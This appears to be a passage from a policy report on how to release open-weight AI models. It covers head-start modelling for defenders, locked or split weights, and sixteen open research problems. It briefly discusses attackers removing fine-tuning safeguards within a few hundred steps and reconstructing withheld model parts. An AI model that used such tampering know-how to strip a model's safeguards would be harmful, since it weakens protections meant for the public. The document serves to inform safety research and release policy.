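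At those rates, the chance of still having no substitute after a year is e^(−0.95), or 39%, for attackers and e^(−0.70), or 50%, for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it adds more to the defenders' expected abilities than to the attackers'. But opportunistic attackers have few substitutes, so a release gives them almost the full benefit. The result can also change if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

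Early access helps only if the selected defenders finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives the probability as

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the defenders' deployment rate per year, λ is the rate at which sophisticated attackers find substitutes, and τ is the length of the head start in years. The baseline deployment rate is 2.5, which means that an average defender needs about five months. The table applies the formula to several lengths of time, for the baseline and for one of Commey's less favourable cases, with a deployment rate of 0.5 and an attacker rate of 4.

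| Head start | Baseline | Slow defenders, fast attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days, as for GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% |
| 90 days | 42% | 7% |
| One year | 70% | 11% |
| No time limit | 72% | 11% |

The eleven days that Z.ai gave its security partners look very short under either set of assumptions. In the less favourable case, waiting longer hardly helps, because attackers usually find a substitute before defenders finish. Commey's rates are illustrations, not estimates, but the table shows why a developer should measure how quickly its partners can install repairs before choosing a release date.

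The full model also counts the benefits of access, opportunistic misuse and the disadvantage of being unable to recall the weights. In the baseline case, a head start of 1.72 years followed by open weights scores slightly better than immediate open weights with safeguards. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as advice, partly because the model limited the head start to two years. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate open weights with safeguards scored best in 43.6%, a head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and open weights with few restrictions in 6.8%.

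These shares depend heavily on the range of assumptions and are not probabilities. Commey found controlled access best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. The paper is most useful for identifying what a release review should measure, such as how long each group needs to find a substitute and how often safeguards block legitimate defensive work, though nobody has good figures for these yet.

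The assumption that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently is also doubtful, because both can get a rival's strong weights on the day they are published. With so many laboratories now publishing weights, this may be the most common way for either group to get a substitute, and it would end a head start early however well the developer planned it.

Commey recommends tying early access to results such as tested repairs and protected systems, not just a date. A developer might publish the weights once its partners had repaired the critical flaws they found and most users had installed the updates. It would still need a final deadline, because some old equipment will never get a repair. In July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects and checks flaws found with AI and passes them to the people who can fix them. Gold Eagle could supply some of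 the evidence a developer would need, but the announcement included no figures on how quickly repairs follow.

To give selected defenders a head start, the developer delays publication, those defenders spend staff time, and defenders outside the group have to wait. The delay does not hinder an attacker who already has a comparable model. Installed repairs are probably the hardest of the measures in this section for a determined attacker to get around, since they work regardless of which model the attacker has.

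### Locked and encrypted weights

In theory, a developer could distribute weights that work only with its permission, either by encrypting the file so that approved processors decrypt it with a key or by tying the model to particular secure hardware. The developer would regain some of its power to withdraw the model, because it could refuse to issue new keys. Concordia AI and Z.ai call such methods promising in concept but note that nobody has demonstrated them at the scale of a frontier model.

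Casper and colleagues are more sceptical. Hardware locks need specialised equipment that many users do not have, and the infrastructure would have to keep up with constantly changing models. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters. GLM-5.3 has thousands of times as many.

A developer could also publish most of a model and keep a few of its layers on its own servers. Users would then depend on those servers for every piece of text the model wrote, which would slow it down. On small models, attackers can already reconstruct small withheld parts fairly easily, and nobody knows how much harder this becomes with larger ones. Anthropic researchers have tried separating certain abilities into modules during training so that a developer can leave them out of the release, but so far only in small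 models.

Split, locked or encrypted models would be slower or more expensive to use, and users would lose some of the privacy and independence that make open weights attractive. Casper and colleagues do not count such models as open-weight in the usual sense, and treat them as possible steps before a full release. An attacker could choose an unlocked model of similar ability, so a lock would matter most for a model much more capable than the open alternatives.

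### Sixteen open technical problems

Many of these measures depend on research that has not been done yet. Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems, grouped here by the stage at which they arise.

| Stage | What researchers still need to find out |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data | How well filtering works for different harms; how to filter across languages, media and model sizes; which data produce which abilities |
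| Training against tampering | How to remove dangerous knowledge durably; how to change a model's beliefs without side effects; how to stop it from using harmful material that a user supplies |
| Testing altered models | How to build rigorous shared tests; which alterations a worst-case test should include; which attacks and defences matter most; how to test thousands of models |
| Staged access | How to protect withheld parts of a model; how to make split models fast and cheap; whether hardware locks or encryption are practical |
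| Tracing | How to make watermarks last; how to establish ancestry across a whole platform; how to prove a training process at scale |

The testing problems probably matter most for a release gate, because reviewers need reliable tests to judge every other safeguard. Researchers often report that a new defence survives thousands of steps of hostile training, but other teams have broken even the best defences within several hundred steps. A developer that relied on the original figure could publish a model whose safeguard an attacker could remove in an afternoon.

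Developers also report little about existing methods. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released between January and October 2025. The documentation for six mentioned choosing training data for safety, and only OpenAI reported testing deliberately altered versions of its model, gpt-oss. None of the documentation mentioned training against tampering, staged release or ways to trace the model. Z.ai's documentation for GLM-4.5 mentioned none of these five practices. Some of these companies may have done work they did not describe, and Z.ai has since staged the release of GLM-5.3.

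Companies have little commercial reason to pay for research on durable safeguards, because these safeguards mostly protect people who are not their customers. Outside researchers could do more of it, but some major developers of open-weight models do not promise to refrain from legal action against people who test their safeguards in good faith, and some put legal or technical obstacles in the testers' way.
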